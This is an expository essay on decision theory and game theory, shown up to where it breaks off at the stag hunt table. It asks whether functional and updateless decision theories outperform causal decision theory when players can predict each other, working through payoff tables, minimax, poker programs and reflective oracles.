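# Do rival decision theories beat causal decision theory when players can predict each other?

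## The claim, the games and the decision theories compared

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Game theory deals with cases where the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. The agents are called players and the situation is called a game, whether it is chess, a price war or two suspects in separate cells. Both subjects usually start from the rule that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it, and an act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sees no need for a separate decision theory for games, since the other player's move is one more thing the agent is unsure about.

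Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, including predictions already made. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. CDT is the prevailing view among those who distinguish the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The newer rivals (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) came largely from the forum Less Wrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their advocates hold that CDT does badly when players can predict one another, and that their own theories do better.

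### The claim

A compact version appears in *Decision Theories*, a primer that the user orthonormal posted on Less Wrong in 2012. Orthonormal imagines an agent, X, who shares a world with other agents. They all choose in private and act at the same moment. What marks X as a causal reasoner, on this account, is an assumption of independence: X could decide one way or another and everyone else's decisions would stay the same. But people put a lot of effort into predicting each other, sometimes with impressive accuracy, and then act on the predictions. That wrecks the independence, and so, orthonormal concludes, in a non-zero-sum game it is possible to "beat" the outcome that CDT gets. (A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's equal loss.)

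The claim's restriction to non-zero-sum games matters because orthonormal grants that the causal reasoner's solution is provably optimal in two-player zero-sum games. Orthonormal also admits in the primer that a full treatment of other agents would need the idea of an equilibrium, and that even this would not settle everything, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. Orthonormal does not claim to know whether agents with the newer theories would bargain their way to a fair split or keep escalating threats against each other, and only hopes they would reach the fair split.

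For a theory to improve on CDT, Orthonormal asks that theorists be able to formalise it at least as well. Its answers should also be at least as good as CDT's. That means it should get every one-player problem right and do no worse than equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, provided the opponent is also willing and able to play the equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, set out below, its followers should reach mutual cooperation with some agents who would defect against a causal reasoner. They should not cooperate with a partner who defects, and arguably they should defect on a partner who would cooperate regardless. They should take one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on its forecast of the player's choice. All these results should follow from a reasonably simple rule, without patches for special cases.

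Two of these demands are verdicts on particular problems, and causal decision theorists dispute both verdicts. One commenter under *Decision Theories* wrote that the argument for defecting looked impeccable, and that it was not a decision theory's job to deliver a preferred answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The list is a fair statement of what the critics want, but it is not a neutral test, because a theory could meet every demand on it without beating CDT by any standard that CDT's defenders accept.

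### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

In Orthonormal's version of the game, two people with somewhat different goals collaborate on a project. In a footnote, they are a writer and an illustrator who have agreed on a compromise for a scene. Either can quietly change their half to suit their own taste, but if both do, the readers get a muddle. The table gives X's utility first and Y's second.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
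|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **X defects** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If Y cooperates, X gets 70 by defecting and 50 by cooperating. If Y defects, X gets 30 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. X gains 20 by defecting in either case, so X doesn't need to predict what Y will do. An act *dominates* another if it does better whatever the other player does, so defecting dominates cooperating for X. The same holds for Y. Two players who follow dominance therefore get 30 each, although they would each get 50 if both cooperated.

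The payoffs already include everything the players care about. Another suggestion in the comments was to "fix" the dilemma by making the players care somewhat about each other, but that changes the payoffs and so changes the game. Suppose each player adds a fraction w of the other's payoff to their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 50 + 50w and defecting yields 70 + 10w. Against a defector, cooperating yields 10 + 70w and defecting yields 30 + 30w. Cooperating is better in both cases when w exceeds one half, so the players no longer face a dilemma, and their cooperation can't be credited to any decision theory.

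Most games have no dominant act, so game theorists use a weaker idea for them. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by being the only one to switch. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a quick way to find equilibria in a table, which is to underline the row player's highest number in each column and the column player's highest number in each row. Any cell with both numbers underlined is an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X's underlined numbers are the 70 and the 30 in the bottom row, and Y's are the 70 and the 30 in the right-hand column, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Here both prefer mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium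 because either could gain 20 by defecting alone.

In some tables no cell gets two underlines. Rock–paper–scissors is the standard example, because for any pair of throws, at least one player would rather have thrown something else. Players can instead use a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with set probabilities. Against an opponent who plays each throw with probability one third, every throw wins, loses and draws equally often, so no throw does better than another, and two players who both mix this way are in equilibrium. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Mixing doesn't help X in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because cooperating with probability c lowers X's average payoff by 20c compared with always defecting.

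### How each theory weighs an act

In a game where both players move at once, the formulas for CDT and EDT differ by one symbol. Here a is an act of X's, s is a move of Y's, and U(a, s) is X's payoff when X plays a and Y plays s.

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

The sums run over Y's possible moves. P(s) is X's probability that Y makes move s, and P(s | a) is the probability of that move given that X performs a. The CDT line is the philosopher David Lewis's formula, simplified for this case. Lewis averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act, and in a simultaneous game each hypothesis only has to specify Y's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other formulations, which agree with Lewis's when a problem meets their background assumptions.

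Let p be X's probability that Y cooperates. By the CDT formula, cooperating is worth 50p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 40p, and defecting is worth 70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p. Defecting is worth 20 more whatever p is, which is the dominance argument again.

Suppose X thinks that Y reasons much as X does and will make the same choice with probability q. By the EDT formula, cooperating is worth 50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q, and defecting is worth 30q + 70(1 − q) = 70 − 40q. Cooperating is therefore worth more when q is above three quarters. At q = 0.8, the figure Schwarz uses for a similar case in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, X expects 42 from cooperating and 38 from defecting. At q = 0.5, X's act is no evidence about Y's, so defecting is better by 20 and the two theories agree.

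These sums show that a causal reasoner does not have to believe the two choices are unrelated, a point the primer's wording obscures. She can agree that q is 0.8, expect Y to defect because she is about to defect herself, and defect anyway. She assumes that her act has no *causal* influence on Y's, which is true in a simultaneous game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for the causal theorist, cooperating in the twin case is auspicious but not efficacious, because it is a good sign about the other player but does nothing to bring about the other player's cooperation. Mutual prediction therefore does not show that CDT makes a factual mistake. The dispute is over whether a correlation that X did not cause should count when X compares acts.

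Another commenter objected to orthonormal that the same disagreement arises without a second player. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 for those who smoke and 0.2 for those who don't. EDT then scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so the evidential reasoner abstains, even though abstaining cannot remove the gene. The causal reasoner smokes and is better off by 1 with or without the gene. Defenders of EDT answer that a real smoker would notice the craving first. The craving would already be evidence of the gene, and smoking would add no more. Orthonormal was not persuaded, and this case is why the primer's "advanced" decision theories do not include EDT, even though EDT's followers take one box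 in Newcomb's problem.

Functional decision theory (FDT) tries to agree with causal decision theory about smoking and with evidential decision theory about cooperating with a copy. The agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs it or accurately predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if the answer were not 7336, both displays would be different. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would not change the other's color. A predictor who models an agent well is linked to her as the two displays are linked. The gene in the smoking case is not, because it computes nothing about her choice. So the FDT agent smokes, and she also cooperates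 with an exact copy of herself.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a general way to tell the two sorts of link apart. They give their agent a graph of what depends on what, and they call working out such a graph from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. This gap does no harm when the act causes everything that correlates with it, because CDT, EDT and FDT then agree. Prediction is one of the things that break this condition, so any advantage FDT has lies in the cases where its definition is least complete.

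Updateless decision theory (UDT) also differs from CDT in when the agent evaluates his options. He chooses a policy, a plan that assigns an act to every observation he might make, based on what looked best before he observed anything. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares also use, is an example. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will give him a lift only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 in town. She predicts this correctly 99% of the time, and being left behind is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. A causal or evidential agent would keep his money once he was safely in town, and the driver would almost always predict this and leave him behind. If her errors are equally likely in both directions, the expected cost before she decides is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a policy of paying and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a policy of not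 paying. The updateless agent therefore adopts the policy of paying, and he pays when he reaches town, although by then paying gains him nothing.

Much of the dispute is about whether that last step is wise. The step is also easy to confuse with resoluteness. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes a resolute agent, who updates his beliefs and then sticks to an earlier plan, from an updateless one, who chooses the policy from the earlier standpoint. The two can behave alike in some problems.

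The remaining theories are closely related. Timeless decision theory (TDT), the predecessor of FDT, treats the agent's ultimate decision as the cause of both the act and other people's valid predictions of it. In ambient decision theory, which *Decision Theories* groups with TDT and UDT, the agent considers only the consequences of her output that she can prove. FDT also overlaps with UDT, since Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies.

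### What a causal reasoner believes about the other player

The CDT formula includes P(s), but CDT does not determine what P(s) should be. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because p drops out of the comparison, but in rock–paper–scissors two reasoners can both follow CDT exactly and choose differently. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. One reasoner studies her opponent's past throws and concludes that he throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, the highest of the three, so she throws paper. Another reasoner assumes that his opponent plays the equilibrium. Every throw then has an expected score of 0, so he may as well mix evenly.

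Orthonormal came to the same view in a reply under *Decision Theories*, writing that some CDT agents treat others as uncertain features of the environment, some look for a Nash equilibrium, and the two kinds will sometimes choose differently. On this view, CDT is a class of theories, so readers should be careful with stories in which "the CDT agent" loses to a shrewd opponent. If the opponent foresees that the forecaster will throw paper and responds with scissors, she loses every round because her forecast was wrong, and a causal reasoner who expected scissors would have thrown rock.

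Game theorists often assume that the players know the payoffs, know that everyone is rational, know that everyone knows this, and so on without end. Schwarz shows in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that these assumptions do not guarantee equilibrium play, even in games with a single equilibrium. In one of his examples, the row player has two acts that do equally well against the column player's equilibrium move, but only one of them belongs to the equilibrium. Under these assumptions she could still choose the other. To rule that out, Schwarz has to add the assumption that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point. Long experience of the same game might also rule it out. So the textbook argument for equilibrium play already assumes that players can predict one another, and those players may well be causal reasoners.

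### Five questions to ask of a game

"Players who can predict each other" covers a great many situations, and CDT does not fare equally well in all of them. Before accepting that a rival theory wins in a particular game, a reader should ask:

1. What can a player secure without predicting anyone? An even mix in rock–paper–scissors averages 0 against every opponent who cannot foresee the actual throws, however clever. A rival theory has to improve on whatever figure of this kind the game allows.

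2. How many equilibria are there? The Prisoner's Dilemma has one. Two friends who each want to turn up at whichever party the other attends have at least two, and knowing that both are rational does not tell either of them where to go.

3. What exactly does the predictor predict? Someone who knows that a player mixes evenly has learned nothing useful. Someone who knows that the next throw is rock has won.

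4. How does the predictor respond? The driver in the desert rewards those she expects to pay, and a rival at rock–paper–scissors uses an equally good forecast to do the player down. An exact copy makes no forecast at all; it just does the same thing.

5. What counts as doing better? Yudkowsky and Soares count the utility an agent can expect to collect on average over repeated encounters with a problem. Causal decision theorists ask which act would have paid more in the situation the agent was actually in, and many of them will cheerfully concede that the other sort of agent ends up richer.

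## Games with one equilibrium: what a player can secure without predicting anyone

Orthonormal followed the primer with a more formal treatment set in a tournament, where programs meet one-on-one in a series of games and can read each other's code. Orthonormal's first idea is that a program should "play defense with a Nash equilibrium", because a program that plays its part of an equilibrium can be sure its opponent won't exploit it. Orthonormal offers this as a fallback for a program that can't work out what its opponent will do, and admits that it is incomplete when a game has several equilibria. But the advice can fail even in a game with a single equilibrium.

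We can test this advice against a player's *security level*, the highest expected payoff she can guarantee whatever the other player does. A *maximin strategy* is one that guarantees it. Here, an opponent exploits her if he holds her below that level. In every equilibrium, her expected payoff is at least her security level if the other player plays his equilibrium strategy, since otherwise she would gain by switching to her maximin strategy. But for the advice to hold, her own equilibrium strategy must guarantee her that level even if he doesn't play his.

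### A zero-sum game, solved

Take a game in which Y pays X the amount in the table, and a negative number means that X pays Y.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

Without randomising, X may lose up to 1 whichever row she picks, and Y may lose up to 2 if he picks the left column or up to 1 if he picks the right. So each player can guarantee only that they lose no more than 1.

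If X plays Top with probability p, she averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against Left, which rises with p, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right, which falls with p. The average she can guarantee is the smaller of the two, and it is highest when they are equal. Setting 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 2/5, so she plays Bottom with probability 3/5 and averages 0.2 against either column. If she mixed evenly, she would average 0.5 against Left but 0 against Right, so an opponent who knew this could hold her to 0.

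Y can do the same calculation. If he plays Left with probability q, X averages 3q − 1 from Top and 1 − 2q from Bottom. These are equal at q = 2/5, where X averages 0.2 whatever she does. Since X can guarantee an average of 0.2 and Y can stop her averaging more, neither gains by switching, and the two mixes form an equilibrium.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes like this in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided the players may mix. In the notation of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax principle*, the theorem is

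v = max_a min_b H(a, b) = min_b max_a H(a, b)

where a and b are the players' strategies, H is what the first player receives and v is the value of the game. On the left, X announces her mix and Y picks the reply that is worst for her. On the right, Y announces his mix first and X picks her best reply. The theorem is that it makes no difference who has to announce.

That is why orthonormal was right to exempt zero-sum games from the claim against causal decision theory. Even if Y reads X's source code and learns that she plays Top two fifths of the time, she still averages 0.2, provided he can't foresee which row her random draw will produce. Likewise, if Y plays his equilibrium mix and X can't foresee his draw, she averages 0.2 whether she follows CDT, FDT or no decision theory at all. The guarantee holds even when a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, because they all have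 the same value and either player's strategy from one is safe against the other's strategy from another.

### The price of safety

A safe mix can earn much less than the best reply to a weak opponent. In rock–paper–scissors, an even mix averages 0 against someone who always throws rock, while paper would earn 1 every round. In the game just solved, X's safe mix earns 0.2 against a player who always chooses Left, while Top would earn 2.

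She can't win the extra without risking a loss. Suppose she throws paper with probability e and otherwise picks evenly among the three throws. On average, she gains e a round if he throws rock and loses e if he throws scissors. Suppose also that she thinks he is a naive rock-thrower with probability r, and that otherwise he has foreseen the extra paper and throws scissors. The change then adds (2r − 1)e a round to her expected payoff, which is a gain only if r is above one half.

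Rock–paper–scissors makes equilibrium play look weaker than it usually is. If we add a fourth throw that loses to the other three, the even mix over the original three is still the equilibrium, and it now wins 1 whenever the opponent plays the fourth. Complicated games have many such bad moves, and an equilibrium player profits from them without knowing which ones her opponent tends to make.

### Poker as a test

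Two-player poker is the best-known large example. Programs can beat professionals at it, even though their programmers relied very little on modelling the opponent.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They computed its strategy by having it play against itself and reduce its regret over past choices. They calculated that a perfect opponent who knew the whole strategy could win about one thousandth of a big blind per hand, so von Neumann's guarantee holds for Cepheus with a small error. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

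No-limit hold'em is too large for that, so Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University approximated an equilibrium instead. Their program, Libratus, began each hand with a strategy for a simplified version of the game, then computed a more detailed one for the rest of the hand during play. Overnight, it filled in branches that its opponents' bets had reached that day. It used this data to fix gaps in its own strategy rather than to exploit its opponents' habits. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over twenty days against four specialists in the two-player game and won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, a margin too large to attribute to luck.

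These matches show that a player can comfortably beat very good human players without predicting them at all, if the game is two-player and zero-sum and gives them enough chances to make mistakes. They don't show that equilibrium play earns the most, since someone with an accurate model of those four professionals might have won more from them.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. No minimax theorem covers that game, because two players can together hurt a third even if the payments always sum to zero. In 2019 Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. This is evidence that the method can work in practice without its guarantee, though the result is much noisier than the one for Libratus. Later work has mostly tried to make programs more general.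 Martin Schmid and colleagues reported in 2023 that one algorithm, Student of Games, played chess and Go strongly and also beat the best openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em.

### Where the guarantee fails

Two-player poker is zero-sum, but the dispute about CDT mainly concerns games that aren't. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) discusses one such game, which he credits to the game theorist Robert Aumann. X's payoff is listed first.

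| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No cell is an equilibrium. From Top and Left, X would rather move to Bottom. Y then prefers Right, X then prefers Top, and Y then prefers Left, which returns them to the start. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and each player will mix only if his two options have the same expected payoff. If X plays Top with probability p, Y expects 6p from Left and 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p from Right, which are equal at p = 1/2. If Y plays Left with probability q, X expects 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q from Top and 6q from Bottom, which are equal at q = 1/2. In the only equilibrium, both players mix evenly and each has an expected payoff of 3.

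Suppose X takes the advice and plays her half of it. The table compares this with a mix that favours Top.

| X's mix | Payoffs if Y plays Left | Payoffs if Y plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top with probability 1/2 | 4, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Top with probability 3/4 | 3, 4.5 | 3, 2.5 |

Her equilibrium strategy guarantees her only 2. She can guarantee 3 by playing Top three quarters of the time, and that is her security level because Y's even mix holds her to 3 whatever she does. If she plays her equilibrium strategy, Y can hold her to 2 by always playing Right. He needn't be malicious to do this, since he gets 3 from either column and so has no reason to avoid Right.

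X's equilibrium probabilities are calculated from *Y's* payoffs, because they must make him indifferent between his two columns, while her maximin probabilities are calculated from her own payoffs. In a zero-sum game his payoffs are hers with the sign changed, so a mix that makes him indifferent also gives her the same expected payoff against both columns, and the two strategies coincide. In other games they generally differ. The argument in *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is also limited to zero-sum games, because it depends on Y's trying to minimise X's reward, which he generally isn't doing in other games.

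The safe mix guarantees exactly the equilibrium payoff. Tennenholtz proves that this happens in any two-by-two game without ties or dominated moves, as long as the player's maximin strategy mixes both moves. If her payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the guarantee and the equilibrium payoff both equal (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c), which is −24/−8 = 3 here and 1/5 in the zero-sum game above. So in these games a player can guarantee her equilibrium payoff without relying on anyone, but she does so by playing her maximin strategy rather than her equilibrium strategy. The equality may fail when the maximin strategy is a single move. In some larger games she can guarantee only part of the equilibrium payoff. For a routing problem in which many players share two communication lines, Tennenholtz finds a strategy that guarantees about eight ninths of it.

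### Maximin or equilibrium?

If X can guarantee 3 and can expect no more than 3 in equilibrium, it seems perverse for X to risk getting less by playing the equilibrium strategy. John Harsanyi, who called such games "unprofitable", held in the 1960s that rational players should use their maximin strategies in them. Aumann had come to a similar view by 1985, when he found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*).

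Aumann had earlier been more hesitant. His 1972 paper with Michael Maschler, *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, is mainly about zero-sum games described move by move rather than by a table of strategies. Theorists usually infer that minimax play is as satisfactory in these games as it is in the table, but Aumann and Maschler gave examples that they thought cast doubt on this. They also discussed an unprofitable non-zero-sum game. According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), they said they did not know what to recommend, though maximin strategies seemed preferable.

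I think the hesitation was justified, because the maximin strategies aren't stable when players can predict each other. Y's maximin strategy is to play Left with probability 1/4, which guarantees him an average of 3. But if he foresees that X will play her maximin strategy, Top with probability 3/4, he does better to always play Left, which gives him an average of 4.5. If she foresees that, she should play Bottom and get 6. A zero-sum game has strategies that are both safe and stable under mutual prediction. In this game, X must choose between a safe strategy that isn't a best response to Y's best response and an equilibrium strategy that isn't safe.

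Ismail points out another weakness of maximin. He takes a game equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's, in which the only equilibrium gives the players 3 and 4, and adds an extra move for each player. Whoever plays it gets 0, and an opponent who has played one of the old moves loses a tiny amount. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, but the maximin strategy is now the extra move, because it guarantees 0 while every other strategy risks the tiny loss. A maximin player therefore gives up the prospect of 3 to avoid a tiny loss, which her opponent could inflict only by giving up the prospect of 4. She acts as if he wanted to hurt her, though he may not.

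As Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out, a maximin player needs to know only her own payoffs, and a computer can find her strategy efficiently by linear programming, whereas nobody knows an efficient general method for finding mixed equilibria. They also prove that in some games, two maximin players each get strictly more than they would in any equilibrium. This result survives small changes to the payoffs, but it requires one player to have at least three moves and the other at least two. *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* (Eilon, 1973) says that players may also be able to improve on the maximin result, but only with restraint and cooperation.

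Outside zero-sum games, a player's equilibrium payoff and the payoff she can secure are therefore separate benchmarks for judging CDT. A rival theory that beats the equilibrium payoff may still do no better than a cautious player.

### What a player has to believe

Whether a causal reasoner should play her part of a unique equilibrium depends on how the game reaches that equilibrium. In the lecture slides *Nash Equilibrium*, Dean (2017) warns that the concept can seem so natural that we don't think hard about why it should hold.

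If she has a dominant act, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, she need believe nothing about the other player.

If the other player has a dominant act and she doesn't, she has to rely on him to use it. The numbers in the following example are deliberately lopsided.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 5 | −1000, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 9, 5 | 8, 4 |

Left gives Y one unit more than Right in either row. Once X rules out Right, Top beats Bottom by 10 to 9. *A very fast intro to classic game theory* calls such a game dominance solvable, meaning that the players can delete dominated moves one after another until each has a single strategy left. Top and Left is the only equilibrium. But if X assigns probability r to Left, Top is worth 10r − 1000(1 − r) and Bottom is worth 9r + 8(1 − r), so Top is better only when r exceeds 1008/1009, about 99.9%. Her security level is 8, from playing Bottom,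 while her equilibrium strategy could leave her with −1,000. Y would lose only one unit by choosing Right, and he might also choose it by misreading the table. In games that take more rounds of deletion, she must also be confident that he is confident that she is rational, and so on.

Mixed equilibria demand something else. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave the standard account in 1995. Call X's probabilities for Y's moves her conjecture about him. If two players both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, then the pair of conjectures is a Nash equilibrium. (With three or more players the conditions are stiffer.)

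In Aumann's game, for example, suppose Y thinks X will play Top with probability 0.6. Left is then worth 3.6 to him and Right 2.8. X knows his conjecture and knows he is rational, so she is certain he will play Left, and her best response is Bottom. But Y knows what she expects and knows she is rational, so he can't keep assigning Top a probability of 0.6. The same reasoning rules out every conjecture he could have about X except a probability of 0.5 for Top.

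In the theorem, the players' beliefs are in equilibrium, and neither player has to randomize. If X thinks Y is equally likely to choose either column, both rows have an expected payoff of 3 for her. So does every mix of them, including the safe mix, which plays Top with probability three quarters. With that belief, she can play safe without lowering her expected payoff. The half-and-half mix describes Y's uncertainty about X, and she has no positive reason to play it.

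If the players don't know each other's conjectures, very little follows about what they will play. In separate 1984 papers, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce identified the strategies that players could rationally choose given only shared knowledge of payoffs and rationality, and called them rationalizable. All four moves in Aumann's game are rationalizable. Top makes sense for X if she expects Y to play Right, Right makes sense for Y if he expects Bottom, Bottom makes sense for X if she expects Left, and Left makes sense for Y if he expects Top. This cycle of expectations can repeat forever without either player being irrational. A causal reasoner who departs from equilibrium in such a game hasn't misapplied her theory.

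### The case for simply forecasting

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey drew a more radical conclusion in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). They held that a player should use whatever evidence she has to form probabilities for what the other will do, then choose the act with the highest expected utility. This is the CDT formula for a simultaneous game, with P(s) left open. They thought game theorists had neglected the difference between how people should play and how they do play because they were looking for "solution concepts". Several distinctions that are important in standard game theory, such as zero-sum versus variable-sum and two players versus many, seemed unimportant to them. Whether the players meet once or repeatedly seemed more important, presumably because repeated play gives a forecaster something to learn from.

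Harsanyi replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objecting that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, that is a fact about the opponent, and a solution concept is an attempt to work out what follows from it. He thought the theory could help players form sensible expectations even when they are not fully rational.

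Harsanyi's point is a good one in the lopsided game above. A forecaster who gave Left and Right equal probability because she had never seen Y play would be ignoring the fact that Left gives him a higher payoff. The point has much less force in Aumann's game, where knowing that everyone is rational rules out nothing. A forecaster there needs other information, and Harsanyi has little reason to object if she uses past behaviour.

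In experiments, people don't consistently play either the equilibrium or the maximin strategy. *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002) tested two such games, one with a riskier equilibrium strategy than the other. As suspected, subjects often departed from the equilibrium, but they didn't reliably play maximin either, and neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play a zero-sum game and an unprofitable game against a computer that played its half of a mixed equilibrium. Only a minority played their own half. More subjects gave every move equal probability in the zero-sum game, and more played the minimax strategy in the unprofitable game.

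That result is unsurprising given the algebra. When the computer plays its equilibrium mix, every move in the human's equilibrium mix has the same expected payoff, so she loses nothing by weighting those moves differently and gets no signal that she has "gone wrong". Only an opponent who noticed and responded could exploit her weighting, and this one didn't. When a player has a record of her actual opponent's play, the Kadane and Larkey approach is therefore the better guide to his next move. If she has no record, or suspects that he is keeping one on her, she can fall back on her equilibrium mix in a zero-sum game, or on her maximin mix in Aumann's game.

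### Causal reasoners who can model each other completely

None of this settles whether CDT can handle players who fully model one another. Besides orthonormal's complaint about independence, there is a logical difficulty, which *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the matcher is going to play heads, the other predicts this and plays tails, but then the matcher predicts that and plays tails too. No pair of moves is consistent with both predictions. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, both run forever.

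Their solution is an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It can be asked whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than p. It answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, which avoids the paradox. Suppose a program asks whether it will return 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite of the answer. If the device answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, so the device is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a device that answers all such questions consistently exists as a mathematical object.

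They then use the oracle to build a causal reasoner. In her model of the world, she can set her own act to 0 or 1 without changing anything else, including the other players' programs. With utilities scaled between 0 and 1, she constructs a test program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of the two acts. This probability exceeds one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. She asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds one half and performs the act that matches the answer.

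Suppose two of these reasoners play matching pennies, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and heads as act 1. If the second player played heads with probability 0.7, heads would be worth 0.7 to the matcher and tails 0.3. Her test program would return 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle would answer yes, and she would play heads for certain. But the second player wants the coins to differ, so he would then play tails for certain, which contradicts the 0.7. The players avoid a contradiction only if both play heads with probability one half. Both test programs then return 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is free to randomise, and its random answers produce the players' mixed strategies.

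The general theorem is that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers the questions about their test programs consistently. So mutual prediction by itself does not defeat CDT. Causal reasoners can know each other's code, treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment, predict each other's probabilities correctly, and still apply CDT without contradiction. Two of the three researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the case against CDT comes from, and the paper isn't a defence of the theory.

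The result does not answer someone who objects to the equilibrium itself, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma these reasoners understand each other perfectly and still get 30 each. Nor does the theorem help a player who wants protection, because it assumes that everyone consults the same oracle and nobody errs. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that for any Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. This is harmless if the game has one equilibrium, but if it has several, as when two friends are each trying to turn up at the same party, the choice of oracle settles which one they play before either of them starts to reason.

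## Games with several equilibria: why coordination needs more than the payoffs

When a game has several equilibria, ordinary players have no oracle to pick one for them, so each has to decide alone which one to play for. In some games it doesn't matter if they decide differently. Equilibria are *interchangeable* if players can each take a strategy from a different one and still end up in equilibrium.

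Two-player zero-sum games always have this property. Suppose (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria of such a game, with X's strategy first, and H is the amount X receives. Then

H(a, b) ≥ H(a′, b) ≥ H(a′, b′) ≥ H(a, b′) ≥ H(a, b)

The first step holds because a is X's best response to b, and the third because a′ is her best response to b′. The second holds because b′ is Y's best response to a′, so it makes X's payoff as low as he can get it, and the fourth holds because b does the same against a. The chain ends where it began, so all four amounts are equal. Therefore a is as good a reply to b′ as a′ is, and b′ is as good a reply to a as b is, so the pair (a, b′) is also an equilibrium. A player in a zero-sum game can therefore pick any equilibrium and ignore the others.

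John Nash called a game solvable only if its equilibria were interchangeable. By that standard, coordination games are unsolvable, because they have several equilibria and the players do well only if they choose strategies from the same one.

### Three coordination games

In the simplest example, X and Y each choose heads or tails and get 1 each if they match, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing tails. But if X plays heads as in the first equilibrium and Y plays tails as in the second, they get nothing, although each has followed orthonormal's advice to play an equilibrium strategy. In a third equilibrium, both mix evenly and average 0.5. X can guarantee an average of 0.5 without any theory, because an even mix has a half chance of matching Y whatever Y does.

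The stag hunt comes from a passage Rousseau published in 1755. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

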